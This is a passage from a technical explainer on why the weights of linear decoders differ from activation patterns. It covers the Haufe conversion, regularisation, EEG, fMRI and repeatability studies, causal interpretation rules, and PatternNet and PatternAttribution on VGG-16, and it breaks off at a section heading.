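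Solving the formula for $w$ gives $w \propto \Sigma_x^{-1}a$, which computes a filter from a known pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest this when the pattern comes from a physical model of the head, or from an earlier recording with the same sources but different noise. In the second case, computing $\Sigma_x$ from the new recording gives a filter that cancels the new noise rather than the old.

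### As many outputs as channels

Some methods extract as many factors as there are channels. Independent component analysis, for example, splits a recording into components that are as statistically independent as possible, without using a target. $W$ is then a square matrix with an inverse, and the backward model can be solved for the data:

$$x = (W^\top)^{-1}\hat s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (W^\top)^{-1}.$$

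There is no residual, and the data covariance cancels out of the formula, so this is the one case where the weights are sufficient. In the two-channel example, suppose the model extracts the disturbance as well as the target, using the filters $(1, -1)$ for $y$ and $(0, 1)$ for $e$. Then

$$W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

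The columns of $A$ are $(1, 0)$, the pattern of the target, and $(1, 1)$, the pattern of the disturbance.

With fewer factors than channels, $W^\top$ has no inverse, and the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for a matrix that isn't square, generally does not give the pattern. For a single filter, the pseudoinverse is $w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is just the filter rescaled. In the two-channel example it is $(0.5, -0.5)$. Subtracting this vector times $y$ from the data leaves $e + 0.5y$ in both channels. The residual in channel 2 contains the target, although channel 2 itself did not, so the condition of the theorem fails. The pseudoinverse is correct if the data have equal variance in every channel and no correlations between channels, but for a single output the filter is then already proportional to the pattern.

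### Fitting the pattern by regression

Parra and colleagues had reached the same patterns in 2005 by another route. They took the extracted factors as given and looked for the matrix that best reconstructs the data from them:

$$\min_A \sum_n \big\lVert x(n) - A\hat s(n)\big\rVert^2.$$

The solution is again $\Sigma_x W\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, because the residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the predictors, which here are the factors. With one output, the fit regresses each channel separately on that output, so a channel cannot get a large coefficient by cancelling noise in another.

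Regression also allows for prior knowledge about the pattern. If the signal probably occupies few channels, one can add a lasso penalty:

$$\min_A \sum_n \big\lVert x(n) - A\hat s(n)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1.$$

For one output, this moves every entry of the pattern towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. In a finite sample, the empty channel of the Gaussian example has a small covariance with the output by chance, which a suitable penalty would remove. Haufe and colleagues mention penalties that favour smooth patterns as another option.

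The regression uses only the model's outputs, not its weights, so it can also be applied to nonlinear models. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, applied it to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They point out that the regression gives only a partial interpretation, the best linear one.

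### What least squares adds

For the most common linear model, the theorem has a deflating consequence. The least-squares weights are $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, so

$$\Sigma_x w = \Sigma_x\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

Multiplying by the data covariance undoes the inversion that produced the noise cancellation, leaving the covariance of each channel with the target. This can be calculated one channel at a time without training a model. For LDA, the pattern is likewise proportional to the difference between the class means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) cites unregularised LDA as a case where the pattern removes the influence of suppressors completely. The difference between the class means also removes it, since a suppressor has the same mean in both classes.

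Haufe and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that least-squares decoding improves the estimate of the target but that its results are no easier to interpret than those of channel-by-channel analysis. The better estimate can still justify training the model, as it does for a brain–computer interface. The model's accuracy on new data also shows how much information the channels together contain about the target.

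Other analyses have no target to calculate covariances with. Someone looking for rhythms in a resting person's EEG, for example, has to extract a factor before asking where it appears. The theorem is more useful there, because the channel-by-channel alternative can't be used until the model has produced $\hat s$.

### When the pattern and the target covariances differ

The equality is exact only for least squares without a penalty, with a single target or uncorrelated outputs, and on the data used to fit the model. Studies differ in which data they use. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes covariances between brain connections and predictions within each training set, whereas *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* uses predictions for participants left out of model fitting.

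Logistic regression, a common classifier that does not minimise squared error, also breaks the exact equality, but the difference can be very small. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 such classifiers on the internal activations of two language models. Each classifier predicted whether copying an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without that reasoning would lead to the right answer. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of the class means was 0.99, but between the pattern and the weights it was only 0.30 for one language model and 0.23 for the other. They built their interventions from averages of the activations and did not use the weights.

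A ridge penalty can make a larger difference. The pattern of a ridge model is proportional to

$$\Sigma_x(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

This splits the target covariances into components along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_x$ and multiplies each component by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the variance of the data in that direction. Components in high-variance directions stay nearly unchanged, and the others shrink. The table shows the result for the two-channel example, where the true pattern is $(1, 0)$.

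| Penalty $\lambda$ | Channel 2's weight relative to channel 1's | Channel 2's pattern entry relative to channel 1's | Variation in $y$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.47 | 92% |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 31% |
| very large | near 0 | 0.90 | 10% |

As the penalty grows, the weights approach the true pattern while the calculated pattern moves away from it. At $\lambda = 1$ the output is proportional to $10y + e$, which still contains a little of the disturbance. Channel 2 consists only of the disturbance, so it covaries with the output. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a factor makes noise channels appear in the pattern, and they suggest checking the decoding accuracy before interpreting a pattern. The second row of the table shows that the pattern can be wrong even when accuracy is good. Channel 2's covariance with the target is zero whatever the penalty,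 so when the target is known, it is useful to compare the calculated pattern with the channels' covariances with the target.

With limited data, the penalty can also make patterns more consistent between samples. Chen and colleagues predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health in 5,260 children from the strength of the connections between 419 brain regions. They repeatedly split the children into two halves, computed a map from each half, and measured the agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical maps. For cognition, the patterns of a kernel ridge model scored 0.75, separate tests of each connection scored 0.58, and the raw weights scored 0.16. Patterns from 200 children per half agreed better than raw weights from about 2,630 per half.

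Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.58 may arise because the patterns were covariances, while the separate tests used a statistic based on correlation. A covariance map also reflects how variable each connection is, which is likely to be similar in both halves. But even a map that repeats almost perfectly can be wrong, because its expected squared error is the sum of its variance between samples and its squared bias, as Chen and colleagues prove. In the two-channel example, a very large penalty would give a pattern near $(1, 0.9)$, which is wrong, in each large sample.

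### Covariance or correlation

Haufe and colleagues insist that the covariance matches the pattern, not the correlation. The correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the channel and the target, so it falls when a channel contains more noise. Suppose one channel records $y$ plus the strong disturbance, with a total variance of 10, and another records $y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Both contain the signal at the same strength and have a covariance of 1 with it, but their correlations with $y$ are 0.32 and 0.71. A correlation map would make the signal look less than half as strong in the first channel, although only the noise differs.

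The choice affects the relative sizes of the entries but not their signs or which of them are zero, so a suppressor's entry is zero in both maps.

Correlation can still be the better choice when large artefacts are slightly related to the task. Suppose people blink a little more often in one condition. An electrode near the eyes might have a standard deviation of 50 microvolts and a correlation of 0.05 with a target of variance 1, which gives a covariance of 2.5. An electrode over the relevant brain area, with a standard deviation of 4 microvolts and a correlation of 0.4, has a covariance of only 1.6, so the covariance map is brightest at the eyes. Haufe and colleagues say that this is not technically wrong, since the blinks do vary with the condition, but a researcher interested in the brain may prefer the correlation map. Correlations are also easier to compare when the features have different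 units, as blood pressure and age do.

### Correlated sources

Patterns cannot separate a brain process from another process correlated with it. Suppose channel 1 records process $s_1$ and channel 2 records process $s_2$, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the target is $s_1$, the best filter is $(1, 0)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0.6)$. In this case the filter, rather than the pattern, shows which channel records $s_1$.

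Haufe and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because channel 2 is statistically dependent on the target. There is a separate dispute about whether a map meant to explain the model should mark a channel that the model ignores. The entry of 0.6 can arise because the brain activates both processes together, or because the experimenter always presented two stimuli at the same time. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that varies the stimuli independently can. Extracting $s_2$ as a second output would also separate the two patterns in this example, but only if the researcher knows about $s_2$ and the two processes do not always occur together.

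Covariance also misses nonlinear relationships. For example, imagining a hand movement weakens a rhythm over the brain's motor areas, which makes the voltage swings smaller but does not necessarily change the average voltage. The raw voltage can then have no covariance with the task. Researchers therefore usually train the decoder on the rhythm's power. The resulting pattern shows at which electrodes the power changes, but Haufe and colleagues caution that a linear model of such nonlinearly processed EEG data cannot recover the true sources inside the brain.

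## What brain recordings and simulations showed

The examples so far had two channels and covariances chosen to make the effect easy to see. Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid to find out how much weights and patterns differ with many channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, also with opposite signs, so the upper right corner contained a strong disturbance but no signal. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise with random correlations between channels.

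The simulation used 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. Logistic regression was trained on each dataset to tell two classes apart, with no penalty, a lasso (L1) penalty or a ridge (L2) penalty. Each map's score was its correlation with the true pattern across the 64 channels, so a perfect map would score 1.

| Map | Agreement with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
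| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class, and all recovered patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner. A significance test would not have removed this error, because the misleading weights recurred in dataset after dataset. Such a test only checks whether a weight differs reliably from zero, and an optimal model's weight on a suppressor also does. The correlation map was instead too faint in the upper left corner, where the distractor added variance, although the signal was equally strong in both corners where it was present.

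The penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern, but converting the weights into patterns helped much more. The three models had very different weights but almost the same patterns. The plain covariance of the data with the class did just as well, as expected from the least-squares result. Haufe and colleagues also extracted the signal by independent component analysis, which used no class labels. Its weights were again large in the wrong corner, but its pattern closely resembled the true one.

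The simulated data followed the linear forward model that the theorem assumes, and the distractor was deliberately made six times as strong as the signal. The scores therefore show how large the error can be under those conditions, but not how common those conditions are in real recordings.

### EEG and fMRI recordings

Nobody knows the true pattern in a real recording, but physics provides a partial check for EEG. A small patch of active brain tissue acts roughly like an electrical dipole, which produces a smooth map of voltages on the scalp. If a map comes from a single brain source, some dipole should reproduce it.

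Haufe and colleagues analysed five minutes of EEG from one person sitting with closed eyes. From 59 electrodes they extracted the five components with the clearest rhythm in the alpha band, between 8 and 13 Hz. For each component they found the dipole source that best explained the pattern and the one that best explained the filter. The dipoles' maps correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only at 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. The sources fitted to the patterns lay in motor and visual areas, where alpha rhythms are known to arise. The sources fitted to the filters all lay at the outer edge of the brain, and would have ended up in the skull or skin if the search had included them. All five filters also had their largest weights over the centre of the head, although three of the rhythms came from the back.

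Haufe and colleagues stress that looking for the source of a filter is wrong in principle and that they did it only as a demonstration, so the poor fit of the filters is unsurprising. The good fit of the patterns is more informative, because the extraction method did not require them to look like the map of a single source.

In the fMRI example, the filters were less misleading. An electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque recorded electrical activity while a scanner measured the blood-flow response around it. The analysis looked for two filters whose outputs were as strongly correlated as possible, one for the voxels and one for the electrode's frequencies at different time lags. The filters had large weights at voxels near the electrode, at high frequencies, and at a lag of about five seconds, all of which are plausible. Someone who read the filters directly would have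 got these main points right.

The patterns were cleaner than the filters. The voxel pattern was smooth and followed the layers of the cortex, and the time course peaked at five seconds and dipped at about fifteen, as other studies of the blood-flow response had found. Haufe and colleagues made this comparison by eye and did not calculate a score for it.

### Strong signals and few false positives

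Weights may also mislead less often than these demonstrations suggest. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen special cases with weak signals. They tested this with real noise, using the 38 usable recordings from electrodes implanted in a resting epilepsy patient. They divided the recordings into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial one-second response to the trials of one condition.

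They varied the strength of this response from 1 to 8 times the noise, in steps of 0.5, and the number of channels containing it from 2 to 38. The noise here is the variation left after averaging over trials, so these ratios can't be compared with the signal-to-noise ratios given earlier. For each combination, they trained two classifiers and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. The first was a support vector machine, which places the boundary so that the gap between the classes is as wide as possible. The second, sparse multiple kernel learning, gives each channel an overall weight and sets many of these weights to zero.

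Both classifiers ranked some signal-free channels too high when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. Signal-free channels seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels. The kernel method made fewer such errors than the support vector machine.

The result for signal strength does not contradict the theory. A stronger signal leaves the direction of the weights unchanged in least squares and LDA, but can change it in a classifier that maximises the gap. The table shows the weights from both rules for the two-channel example, where the disturbance is +3 or −3 in both channels and only channel 1 has signal. The weights are rescaled so that channel 1 has weight 1.

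| Signal strength | Least-squares weights | Widest-gap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 12 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.33) |
| 30 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.11) |

At strength 12, channel 1 is 9 or 15 for one class and −9 or −15 for the other, so the disturbance no longer causes errors. Cancelling it completely would leave a gap of 17.0 between the classes, while the weights in the table leave 19.0. This is a likely reason signal-free channels lost their weight in the strong-signal trials. The reassurance may therefore not apply to other classifiers.

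The result for widespread signals is partly due to the number of channels that contain the signal. If 36 of the 38 channels contain it, the ten highest-ranked channels can include at most two false positives, and a random ranking would include about 0.5 on average. If only two channels contain it, any ten channels include at least eight without signal. Real signals can be strong enough for the favourable result. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda put the response to pictures of faces in one recording at about 5 times the noise. However, they also report that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2% to 20% of channels respond to a given condition.

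They also did not vary the correlations between channels, which give a suppressor its weight, and they suggest repeating the test on fMRI, where they expect neighbouring measurements to be more alike. They conclude that weights can be trusted in some cases, but that it is not straightforward to tell which. They recommend comparing several models with separate tests of each channel. Those tests also produced false positives at ratios above 4, but these came from chance differences between conditions, which shrink as the number of trials grows, unlike the optimal weight on a suppressor.

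### Repeatability

If a map describes the brain and not just one sample, a second group of people should produce a similar map. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested this with fMRI from healthy young adults. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them in half and trained a separate model on each half, repeating this 100 times. The models predicted three measures of cognition from the strength of 70,500 connections between brain regions. The table gives the range of average agreement over the three measures, as an intraclass correlation. Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connections.

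| Model | Raw weights | Converted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.39 |

Conversion raised the average agreement every time, but it remained poor. In one typical split, the converted weights for fluid intelligence pointed to the temporal cortex in one half of the participants and to the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other. The agreement also varied more from split to split after conversion. For ridge regression, its standard deviation rose from 0.04 to about 0.2. When the models predicted sex, which they did much more accurately, conversion improved the agreement for lasso and ridge but slightly reduced it for kernel ridge, from 0.48 to 0.44.

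Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more people, about 2,630 children per half. Conversion raised the agreement of kernel ridge maps from 0.16 to 0.75 for cognition, as described earlier, from 0.09 to 0.57 for personality, and from 0.08 to 0.53 for mental health. With lasso, agreement for cognition rose from 0.02 to 0.60. Converted maps from different kinds of model also correlated with one another, at 0.63 to 0.97. The two studies had similar results with 400 people per half, so sample size probably explains most of the difference between them.

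The studies differ on whether conversion gives more repeatable maps than testing each connection separately. Tian and Zalesky reported that the separate tests gave the most repeatable maps in their data, although repeatability was still below 0.4 for cognition. Chen and colleagues found the converted maps more repeatable. They suggested that a penalised model pulls its predictions towards the average, which may make them more repeatable than the test scores.

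The formula for the pattern helps to explain why conversion stabilises a map. If the filters from two samples differ by a vector $d$, their patterns differ by $\Sigma_x d$, apart from scaling. With tens of thousands of connections and a few thousand people, many different filters give nearly the same predictions, because they differ mainly in directions where the data hardly vary. Multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ nearly removes these differences. It also concentrates every map on a few high-variance directions, so two maps can agree or disagree partly by chance. This may be why the agreement varied so much between Tian and Zalesky's splits. They compared the average agreement with that of models trained on shuffled scores, and the real maps agreed more than expected by chance.

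Many studies measure repeatability in a way that greatly overstates it. They divide one sample into ten parts, leave out each part in turn and compare the ten resulting sets of weights. Any two of these sets share eight ninths of their training data. For ridge regression, Tian and Zalesky found agreement above 0.98 with this method, even though the raw weights hardly agreed between separate groups.

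### How recent studies use the conversion

Some neuroimaging groups now routinely convert their weights. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* calls interpreting raw regression weights potentially "highly misleading" and illustrates this with the opposite-sign variant of the two-channel example, using head motion as the disturbance. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies its conversion with the same example, but with "noise" in place of motion.

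Other studies rely more heavily on the converted map. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* correlates 317 measurements of the body with a model's predictions and corrects for the number of tests. A measurement unrelated to cognition could still pass if the model happened to give it some weight. *Multilayer meta-matching*, which adapts models trained on large datasets to small ones, uses the converted weights of a kernel ridge model trained on a full dataset as a "pseudo ground truth" for judging other maps. The comparison can show whether a map from little data matches one from more data, but both could contain the same error, since a penalised model can leave noise in its output.

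Some researchers still interpret raw weights. *Recognition of flight cadets brain functional magnetic resonance imaging data* averages the absolute weights of a support vector machine over five overlapping training sets and treats the largest as marking the key brain regions. Averaging makes the resulting map look stable but does not separate signal from noise cancellation, and taking absolute values discards the sign.

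### What a relevant feature says about cause and effect

Neuroscientists often want to know whether a brain region responds to a stimulus or helps to produce a behaviour, but they cannot learn this from a pattern alone. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, by Weichwald and colleagues, sets out when a model supports such causal statements. The rules use the relevance of a feature, not the size of its weight. A feature is relevant for encoding if it is statistically dependent on the experimental condition when considered alone. It is relevant for decoding if it is still dependent on the condition given all the other features, so that leaving it out would raise the lowest achievable error rate.

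| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
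| No | Yes | Context | Context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

If an experimenter randomises a stimulus, any feature that varies with it must be one of its effects. Responses can't be randomised in the same way, so when activity in a region predicts a movement, the activity may cause the movement, or another process may cause both.

A decoder alone cannot show which features the stimulus $S$ affects. In the diagram $S \rightarrow X_1 \leftarrow X_2$, the suppressor $X_2$ improves decoding although the stimulus has no effect on it. In $S \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow X_2$, the stimulus affects $X_2$, but adding $X_2$ to a decoder that already has $X_1$ does not improve decoding. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear decoders. The features labelled "context" are suppressors. Others had called them confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues reject that name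 because it suggests that these features spoil the analysis and cannot be interpreted.

Using both kinds of model rules out some causal explanations, but often fewer than researchers would like. One example is the claim that the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. If this is true, amygdala activity should predict memory on its own but add nothing once hippocampal activity is known. Finding both would show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory, because the results would look the same if the hippocampus influenced both memory and the amygdala.

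Weichwald and colleagues see converting filters into patterns as an easy way to get both kinds of model from one linear decoder. This requires all variables to be jointly Gaussian, because zero covariance generally means independence only in that case.

The rules also assume that no independence results from an exact cancellation, an assumption called *faithfulness*. The earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.5 violates it, because channel 2 contained the signal at half strength but had a weight of zero. According to the table, channel 2 would be an indirect effect of the stimulus, even if the signal had reached it directly. Exact cancellations should be rare, but with limited data a near-cancellation can look like an exact one.

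Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG from 18 men who either rested or planned to reach for a target. They concluded that the instruction to plan directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second over sensorimotor areas, visual areas or both, and that rhythms in higher areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, changed only because other brain activity had changed. An effect counts as direct only relative to the features in the analysis, so adding a recording of some intermediate process could make a direct effect indirect.

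## PatternNet and PatternAttribution: carrying the correction into deep networks

A deep neural network is made of units called neurons, most of which begin by computing a weighted sum of their inputs. Each of these neurons therefore has its own filter, which can differ from its pattern just as a brain decoder's filter can. Kindermans and colleagues made the first attempt to correct for this difference throughout a network, in a paper posted in May 2017 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. The paper introduces PatternNet, which draws the signal that a network detects, and PatternAttribution, which divides the network's output among the input features.

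### The linear model as a test

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a method for explaining deep networks should at least explain a linear model correctly, since that is the simplest neural network. Several popular methods do not, including DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, which are meant to show what in the input activated a neuron. These two differ from the gradient only in how they treat *rectifiers*, the steps in a network that replace negative values with zero. A linear model has no rectifiers, so both methods return its gradient, which is its filter. For the two-channel model they give $(1, -1)$, although the pattern is $(1, 0)$.

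Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. In its basic form, it gives each input of a linear model a score equal to its weight times its value, written $w \odot x$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If $y = 1$ and $e = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and LRP gives $(4, -3)$. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same scores. The scores add up to the output of 1, but most of their size comes from the disturbance. If $e$ is −3, the target and the output stay the same, but the scores become $(-2, 3)$. Multiplying the filter by the signal alone gives $(1, 0)$ in both cases.

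One could defend $(4, -3)$ as a correct account of the arithmetic, since the model did take 4 and subtract 3. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what an explanation should describe, and Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

| What the explanation describes | Linear model | Example with $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function: how the model extracts its output | $w$ | (1, −1) |
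| Signal: what the model detects in the input | $a\,y$ | (1, 0) |
| Attribution: how much each part of the signal contributes to the output | $w \odot a\,y$ | (1, 0) |

A gradient is therefore a correct description of the function, and goes wrong only when someone presents it as the signal.

Signal and attribution coincide here because only one channel contains the signal. They differ in the earlier example, where the signal has strength 1 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2. The table shows that example for $y = 1$, with the weights scaled to pass the signal at full strength.

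| Noise correlation | Function | Signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 0.8 | (1.33, −0.67) | (1, 0.5) | (1.33, −0.33) |

A channel without signal always gets an attribution of zero, which is the main improvement over the weights. For channels with signal, the size and sign of the attribution still depend on the noise, because the weights do. The −0.33 in the last row is correct in the sense that signal in channel 2 lowers the output.

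### Estimating the signal in one neuron

For a neuron in the middle of a network, nobody knows what the target is. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use the neuron's own weighted sum, $y = w^\top x$, in place of a target. They look for a *signal estimator*, a rule $S(x)$ that guesses which part of the neuron's input is signal and leaves the rest, $x - S(x)$, as distractor. The signal should produce the whole output and the distractor none of it:

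$$w^\top s = y, \qquad w^\top d = 0.$$

These conditions are too weak to identify the signal. Any direction $u$ that isn't perpendicular to the filter $w$ satisfies them when scaled as $\hat s = u\,y/(w^\top u)$. In the two-channel example, $u = (0, 1)$ gives the estimate $(0, -1)\,y$, which places the entire signal in the channel that contains no signal.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a quality score, $\rho$ (rho), which measures how much of the neuron's output can still be predicted from the supposed distractor:

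$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top(x - S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ contains the weights for this prediction, and ordinary least-squares regression finds the best $v$. If the distractor still predicts the output well, the estimator has left signal in the distractor and $\rho$ is near 0. If the distractor can't predict the output at all, even with the best $v$, $\rho$ is 1.

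Existing methods correspond to simple estimators. Basic LRP uses the *identity estimator*, which treats the whole input as signal. DeConvNet and guided backpropagation implicitly use the *filter-based estimator*, which assumes the signal points in the direction of the weights. The table compares these estimators with the linear estimator $S(x) = a\,w^\top x$ for the input $(4, 3)$.

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Remaining distractor | Attribution | $\rho$ |
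|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | 1, as nothing remains |
| Filter-based | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.84 |
| Linear | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The filter-based estimate is the same as the pseudoinverse's, so half of the target remains in both channels. The score is still 0.84 because the disturbance is strong enough to mask this remainder. With a disturbance of ±1 instead of ±3, the same wrong estimate would score 0.55. So $\rho$ is mainly useful for comparing estimators for the same neuron.

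For the best linear estimator, Kindermans and colleagues require the distractor to have no covariance with the output, so that $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(S(x), y)$. Haufe and colleagues set the same condition for their residual, so $a$ is the pattern from their conversion formula, $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$.

### The two-part estimator

Many neurons in image networks are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. They output $w^\top x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every negative sum has the same effect on later layers, so the filter needs to cancel the distractor only among inputs that activate the neuron. The distractor may look quite different among the other inputs. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use one pattern for each case:

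$$S(x) = \begin{cases} a_+\,w^\top x & \text{if } w^\top x > 0,\\ a_-\,w^\top x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first pattern is

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[xy] - w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]},$$

where $E_+$ is the average over inputs that activate the neuron and $E[y]$ is the average of $y$ over all inputs. The formula for $a_-$ is the same with averages over the remaining inputs.

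The derivation starts from the same condition as before. The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is the sum of contributions from the activating inputs and from the rest. Kindermans and colleagues require the estimated signal to match the data in each contribution separately. A perfect $\rho$ requires only that the totals match, so other solutions exist. In the formula for $a_+$, the numerator is the data's contribution from the activating inputs, and the denominator scales the pattern so that $w^\top a_+ = 1$.

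A small example shows how much the choice of solution can matter. Suppose that channel 1 records cat features, channel 2 records dog features, and a neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. Half of the images are cats with input $(1, 0)$ and half are dogs with input $(0, 1)$, so $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The linear pattern is $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the two-part patterns are $a_+ = (1, 0)$ and $a_- = (0, -1)$. The linear estimator leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$ as the distractor in every image, while the two-part estimator leaves no distractor. Both remainders are the same for every image, so they contain no information about $y$ and don't lower either estimator's score on $\rho$.

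Their attributions for a cat image still differ. The linear estimator gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of the credit goes to the dog channel even though that channel is zero. The two-part estimator gives $(1, 0)$. The first answer makes some sense, because the absence of dog features is evidence for a cat, but the second is better for seeing what in this image activated the neuron.

### From one neuron to the whole network

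A program computes a gradient by working backwards from the chosen output, multiplying by the weights at each layer and stopping at neurons that were inactive. PatternNet does the same but replaces each neuron's $w$ with $a_+$, which produces a colour image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution uses $w \odot a_+$ instead, which produces a map of contributions to the output. Calculating the patterns for a large image network took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

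Both methods are correct for a single linear neuron, but this does not make them correct for several linear neurons in sequence. Suppose that a network computes $x_1 - x_2$ in two steps:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = 2x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2.$$

In the two-channel example, $h_1 = y + 2e$ and $h_2 = 2e$. Only $h_1$ contains the target, so the output neuron's pattern is $(1, 0)$ and both methods pass everything back to $h_1$. But $h_1$ varies mostly with the disturbance, and the two input channels have covariances of 19 and 18 with $h_1$. Dividing these by the variance of $h_1$, which is 37, gives the pattern $(0.51, 0.49)$. Because the filter of $h_1$ is $(1, 1)$, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both end with $(0.51, 0.49)$. The channel without signal receives almost half of the credit, although the network computes the same function as the original linear model.

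The error arises because the methods treat each neuron separately and count everything that varies with a neuron's output as that neuron's signal. But a neuron may pass on a disturbance that a later layer cancels. ReLUs don't prevent the error, since adding 8 to $h_1$ and $h_2$ would keep both neurons active and leave the patterns unchanged.

### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimators on VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. It has 13 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. They calculated the patterns on one half of the training images and the prediction weights $v$ on the other half, then measured $\rho$ on 50,000 validation images not used in either step.

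Estimators that used random directions removed almost none of the correlation between distractor and output. The filter-based estimator did clearly better in the first layer, which suggests that filters and patterns are similar there, but in higher layers it did little better than random directions. The linear and two-part estimators scored much higher in every layer. They were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers, but the two-part estimator was better in the dense layers.

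The second experiment tested attributions for the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked, they replaced each patch with its average colour until they had replaced 100 patches, about a sixth of the image. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly.

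| Rank | How the patches were ordered |
|---|---|
| 1 (fastest loss of confidence) | Two-part estimator (PatternAttribution) |
| 2 | Identity estimator (basic LRP) |
| 3 | Filter-based estimator |
| 4 | Linear estimator |
| 5 | Random order |

The two-part estimator performed best by a large margin. The linear estimator's poor result is more surprising, because it had scored far higher on $\rho$ than the filter-based estimator. Evidently, a good score for individual neurons does not guarantee a good map for the network. The cat-and-dog example suggests that one reason is that two estimators with equally good scores can give different attributions.

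Removing patches is also a questionable way to judge a method meant to ignore distractors. In a linear model whose inputs average zero, replacing input $i$ with its average lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$. This is the LRP score, so the test would favour $(4, -3)$ over $(1, 0)$ in the two-channel example. PatternAttribution's success shows that its maps find patches to which VGG-16 is sensitive, but those patches may contain something the network uses to cancel noise rather than signal.

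### What a high $\rho$ can prove

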